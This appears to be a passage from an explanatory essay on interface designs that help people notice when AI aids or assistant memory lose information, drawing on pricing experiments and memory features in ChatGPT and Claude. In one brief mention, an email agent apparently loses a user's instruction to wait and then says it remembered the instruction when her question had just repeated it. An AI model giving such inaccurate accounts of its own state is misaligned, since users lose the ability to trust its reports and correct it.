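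People who saw the short formula were best at predicting the model's price, but people who saw either formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw none. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices a tenth as high. Understanding how the model reached its answer didn't help people notice that it had left something out.

These two experiments also included people who had no model. They were less accurate than people with a model on ordinary flats, but more accurate on a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where the people who saw a formula did worst.

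Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula overloaded people with numbers, so they overlooked the odd layout. Another possible cause was that participants had to guess the model's price before seeing it. People without the formula often assumed the model would account for the odd layout and guessed too low. Their low guess stayed on the screen and may have lowered their own estimate.

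The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, removed that step and used only the simpler model. People who saw the formula still stayed closer to the inflated prices, which supports the overload explanation. Half of the participants saw a message in red beside the odd flats, pointing out the "unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and asking them to take it into account. The message moved their estimates away from the inflated prices. Among those who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference.

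The warning message was hard to miss, but its benefit was modest. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, it lowered estimates by a third of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, someone who saw the message would give a lower estimate than someone who didn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing.

The researchers already knew which flats were odd, but a product would have to detect them. They suggest using a second model for this, though it would sometimes raise false alarms. The experiment also can't show whether people would wrongly mark down an odd flat that the model had priced correctly.

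A lost input doesn't always leave anything unusual behind, either. The invented flat stood out because two visible numbers clashed, but the child-welfare tool's false zeros looked just like correct ones. This kind of warning is better suited to a medical record that lists insulin but no diabetes, because the remaining facts suggest that something is missing.

Asking people to make their own estimate before they see the aid's answer may also help. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned there would be a model. This time, people who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the first estimate made people look at each flat more carefully, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

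### Naming what the model can't see

Designers often know in advance that a model lacks certain information. The Allegheny County tool, for example, has no access to what a caller says on the phone. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which call workers were unsure what information the tool had and wanted the interface to make this clearer.

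Holstein and colleagues tested such a notice with 664 people, who judged the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. As in the New York experiments, participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's price estimate. The researchers had withheld three of the facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. This cut the model's accuracy score from 81% to 70%.

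Participants first priced 12 practice houses and learned the real price after each one. They then priced 12 more without feedback. The researchers chose the houses so that the withheld facts would have raised the model's price for half of them and lowered it for the other half. Participants therefore could not succeed by always pricing higher than the model.

One group saw no notice about the withheld facts, and a second saw a notice before the practice houses. A third group also saw the notice beside every house, with the three facts highlighted in yellow and a suggestion to account for the gap.

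| Notice about the missing facts | How much closer people came to the real price than the model did |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

Neither notice significantly changed overall accuracy. Average accuracy was highest with the repeated notice, so it may have had a small benefit that the experiment couldn't confirm.

The repeated notice did change how the 172 people with more experience of looking at homes used the model. Without it, many seem to have disregarded the model's price. One who had seen only the first notice wrote that the model's predictions hadn't helped, "especially since they were missing information". With the repeated notice, this group's estimates followed the model's price and the three missing facts much more closely. One person sensibly assumed that the model was "taking an average stance"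 on the facts it lacked, then moved its price up or down accordingly.

The single notice made less experienced people slightly less accurate, though the effect was barely statistically significant. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice reduced their trust in the model without helping them use it better. A general disclaimer that an assistant may forget things could have the same drawback, since it doesn't tell the user what to check.

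The task may have been too easy for the notices to improve accuracy. In comments after the experiment, 80% of participants mentioned using at least one of the missing facts, and the share was similar in every group. They had only eight facts to read and learned from the practice houses which ones mattered. Hotline workers have hundreds of facts and don't find out straight away whether they were right. Holstein and colleagues think notices could help more in those conditions but didn't test this.

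Naming a missing fact can also lead people to count it twice. If houses with poor heating are usually old, a model that uses age already predicts a lower price for them, and a person who lowers that price again because of the heating will lower it too much. In the Ames data, adding the type of heating improved the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, because other facts carried much of the same information. The participants didn't make this mistake, but they had little opportunity to, because most of the houses they saw had the same heating.

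These notices were possible because the same three facts were missing every time. A similar notice wouldn't have revealed the failed queries in the child-welfare case, because jail bookings were among the facts the tool was supposed to receive. Software has to check which inputs arrived in each case to reveal that kind of loss.

### Memory that users can open

With a language-model assistant, the missing information may be something the user said last week. *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and Gutierrez, 2023) described a prototype meant to show users exactly what the model would receive. It turned each message in a conversation into an object that users could edit, delete, move or hide from the model. Hidden messages turned grey on the screen. Users could also ask the model to condense several messages into a summary, then click on the summary to see the originals.

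An interface like this could have helped Summer Yue, whose email agent apparently lost her instruction to wait. She could have opened the summary, seen that the instruction was missing and typed it in again. But Memory Sandbox users choose when to summarise, so they know when there is a summary to check, whereas Yue's agent summarised automatically in the middle of a task. The prototype also shows only what the model receives, so it can't reveal when the model fails to follow an instruction it has received.

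Huang and colleagues left user tests to future work, and there still seems to be no published controlled test of whether visible memory helps people spot a lost fact. The closest evidence is a 2025 pilot study, cited in *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), in which memory lowered people's assessments of a chatbot when the memory was hidden and raised them when it was visible. This result concerns people's opinions and doesn't show that anyone used the display to check for gaps.

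People sometimes notice without help that an aid has lost information. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), participants noticed that their chatbots didn't consistently remember earlier conversations. Reports like these can't show how many other losses the participants missed.

Today's memory pages are easier to use than the prototype but less exact. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may omit a detail that is less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or from a source that the page doesn't display individually. So if a penicillin allergy isn't in the summary, the user can't tell whether ChatGPT has lost it. An older version of the feature keeps a more explicit list of individual memories, and some users can switch back to it. That list is probably better for finding a gap, even if the newer system remembers more.

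The newer summary also changes as ChatGPT updates it, so a user who finds the allergy there can't assume it will stay. OpenAI recommends saved memories for "anything you want it to always remember". That is good advice for an allergy, but the user has to know about the feature. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) didn't know that tools for managing memory existed. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memories, found that the system, rather than the user, made most of the decisions about what to store.

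In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT still failed to recall about one fact in six and to follow more than a quarter of users' preferences in 2026. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results as 82.8% for factual recall, up from 67.9% in 2025, and 71.3% for adherence to preferences, up from 55.3%.

Claude's memory page should make gaps easier to find, because Anthropic says the page lists everything Claude remembers, but users still have to check it. When Anthropic moved people to a new memory system in 2026, it told those who thought Claude had forgotten something to export their old memory and paste it back in with the missing part highlighted. They could export it until 9 September. This helped only people who had already noticed a loss. A comparison of the old and new memories could have shown everyone what had changed.

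Users can misjudge where a memory applies even when the memory page is complete. In Cowork, a product for handing over longer tasks, Claude can use its memory when Cowork runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the user's computer. A user could see an instruction on the memory page and then start a local task in which Claude doesn't have it. Each project also has a separate memory.

A notice is more useful when it appears as soon as the aid fails to save a fact, because the user can still write the fact down somewhere else. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude tells users when it can't save certain kinds of information, such as immigration status or criminal history. But for sensitive topics such as health, the default notice appears only once. A user who sees that notice after mentioning their politics in March might get no warning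 in June, when Claude doesn't save their penicillin allergy. If they turn on storage of sensitive topics in July, they have to mention the allergy again, because Claude doesn't go back and save it.

Users sometimes want an AI to leave information out of its memory. Xu and colleagues collected 179 examples of things people had told an AI and wanted it to forget. They built FENCE, which stops an assistant from remembering conversations on topics the user selects. In a trial with 15 people, participants reported a clearer understanding of what the system would remember and why. The trial concerned privacy and didn't test whether people noticed when a useful fact was missing. Someone who excludes health conversations to keep a diagnosis private could also exclude an allergy mentioned in the same conversation, unless they make an exception for it.

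Memory pages also show only what the assistant has stored for later use. They don't show whether compaction has removed an instruction the user gave an hour ago in the current conversation.

### Listing the facts behind an answer

An assistant could instead state what it is relying on before it answers or acts. Asked to plan a dinner, it might begin with "four guests, one vegetarian, £40, no allergies on record". This would expose more kinds of loss than a memory page, because a guest's nut allergy would be missing from the list whether the assistant had never saved it, deleted it or failed to find it. The user would also see the list in time to correct it. The list wouldn't help if the assistant included the allergy and then suggested almond macarons anyway.

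Software can copy the list from the material it gives the model, which reliably shows what the model received but not what it used. The model can also write its own account, but this may be wrong. Yue's agent said it remembered her instruction when her question had just repeated it. For standing instructions, it is safer for the software to display a separately stored list.

Without the words "no allergies on record", the user would have to notice that the list didn't mention allergies, and people given the pruned fault tree were bad at noticing that kind of gap. Designers know that allergies matter, so they can include a fixed line for them. They are less likely to include a line for whether the user has a cat, which matters when the user asks about lilies.

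The nearest feature in ChatGPT is the "Sources" list that may appear below a reply. It can include old chats, saved memories, files and emails, which the user may be able to open or mark as irrelevant. Claude shows when it searches past chats and links to those it refers to. These features show what the assistant found, but the user has to work out what it failed to find. Users seem to want more of this information. A participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* called displays of how memory influenced a response "necessary".

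Showing the list before rather than after the answer may change how people use it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge products from customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either order. People tended to underestimate how much the summary had affected them.

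By analogy, an assistant's answer may shape how a user reads the sources beneath it, but a link to the user's own words could still change their mind. The analogy is loose because the participants were judging products such as a camera and a dog leash and weren't looking for missing information.

Many people may not read the list. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people were given six general-knowledge questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited, but people still accepted wrong answers. Some always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself.

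If people treat a list of facts the same way, the list will mainly help those who already check. But users should find a list of facts about themselves much easier to check than a claim about South American plants, because they already know facts such as their own allergies.

Neither study measured how many lost facts people would catch with a list. To find out, researchers could remove one fact from an assistant's memory and show some users a list before the answer, some a list after it and some no list. They would then count how many users noticed the omission before acting. They would also need to give some users an assistant with nothing missing, to measure false alarms.

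### The costs of showing more

A display can increase trust without giving people a good reason for it. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed a chatbot, and some saw a visualisation based on the model's internal workings. The visualisation raised their trust in the chatbot but not their confidence that they could predict its behaviour. The study suggests that people may have found the display reassuring in itself.

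The evidence from the flat-pricing experiments is more mixed. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the short, visible formula than in the long, hidden one, but they didn't follow its prices any more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment. People's reported trust in an aid doesn't reliably predict how they will use it.

A list of inputs creates a more specific risk because it can look complete. De-Arteaga and colleagues worried that call workers who were shown the child-welfare tool's inputs might stop opening the original records.

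Extra detail can also make people less accurate. In the first two experiments with flats, people who saw the eight-part formula made larger errors on ordinary flats, on average, than the other groups with a model, including the group given the same model with its formula hidden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. That is reasonable for a formula, but a notice about a missing allergy has to appear automatically, because the user doesn't know to ask for it.

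A list of the facts an assistant has takes time to read, even when it doesn't confuse anyone. Suppose the assistant shows this list before every reply, the list takes ten seconds to read, and one reply in 200 lacks an important fact. The user would spend about 33 minutes reading for each missing fact, or about 67 minutes for each one they noticed if they noticed half. That could be worthwhile before an agent deletes a year of email, but few people would accept it for dinner suggestions. If the list appeared only before actions that are hard to undo, and missing facts were just as common there, noticing each one would take as much reading but be worth more.

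The calculation assumes that people keep reading after 199 lists with nothing wrong. In the follow-up to the flight task, the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no significant effect. The repeated notice about the Ames houses affected how experienced people worked, but they saw it only 24 times, in one paid session. The red warning appeared beside only two of the eight test flats and was justified both times, which are unusually good conditions for a warning.

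Software can come close to those conditions when it has an exact record of what should be present. If an instruction is on a list before compaction but missing from the material the model receives afterwards, a program can restore it or alert the user, and otherwise need not interrupt anyone. Deciding whether a clinical note lacks an important fact is harder because it takes judgement, and automated judges raised many false alarms when used on real notes.
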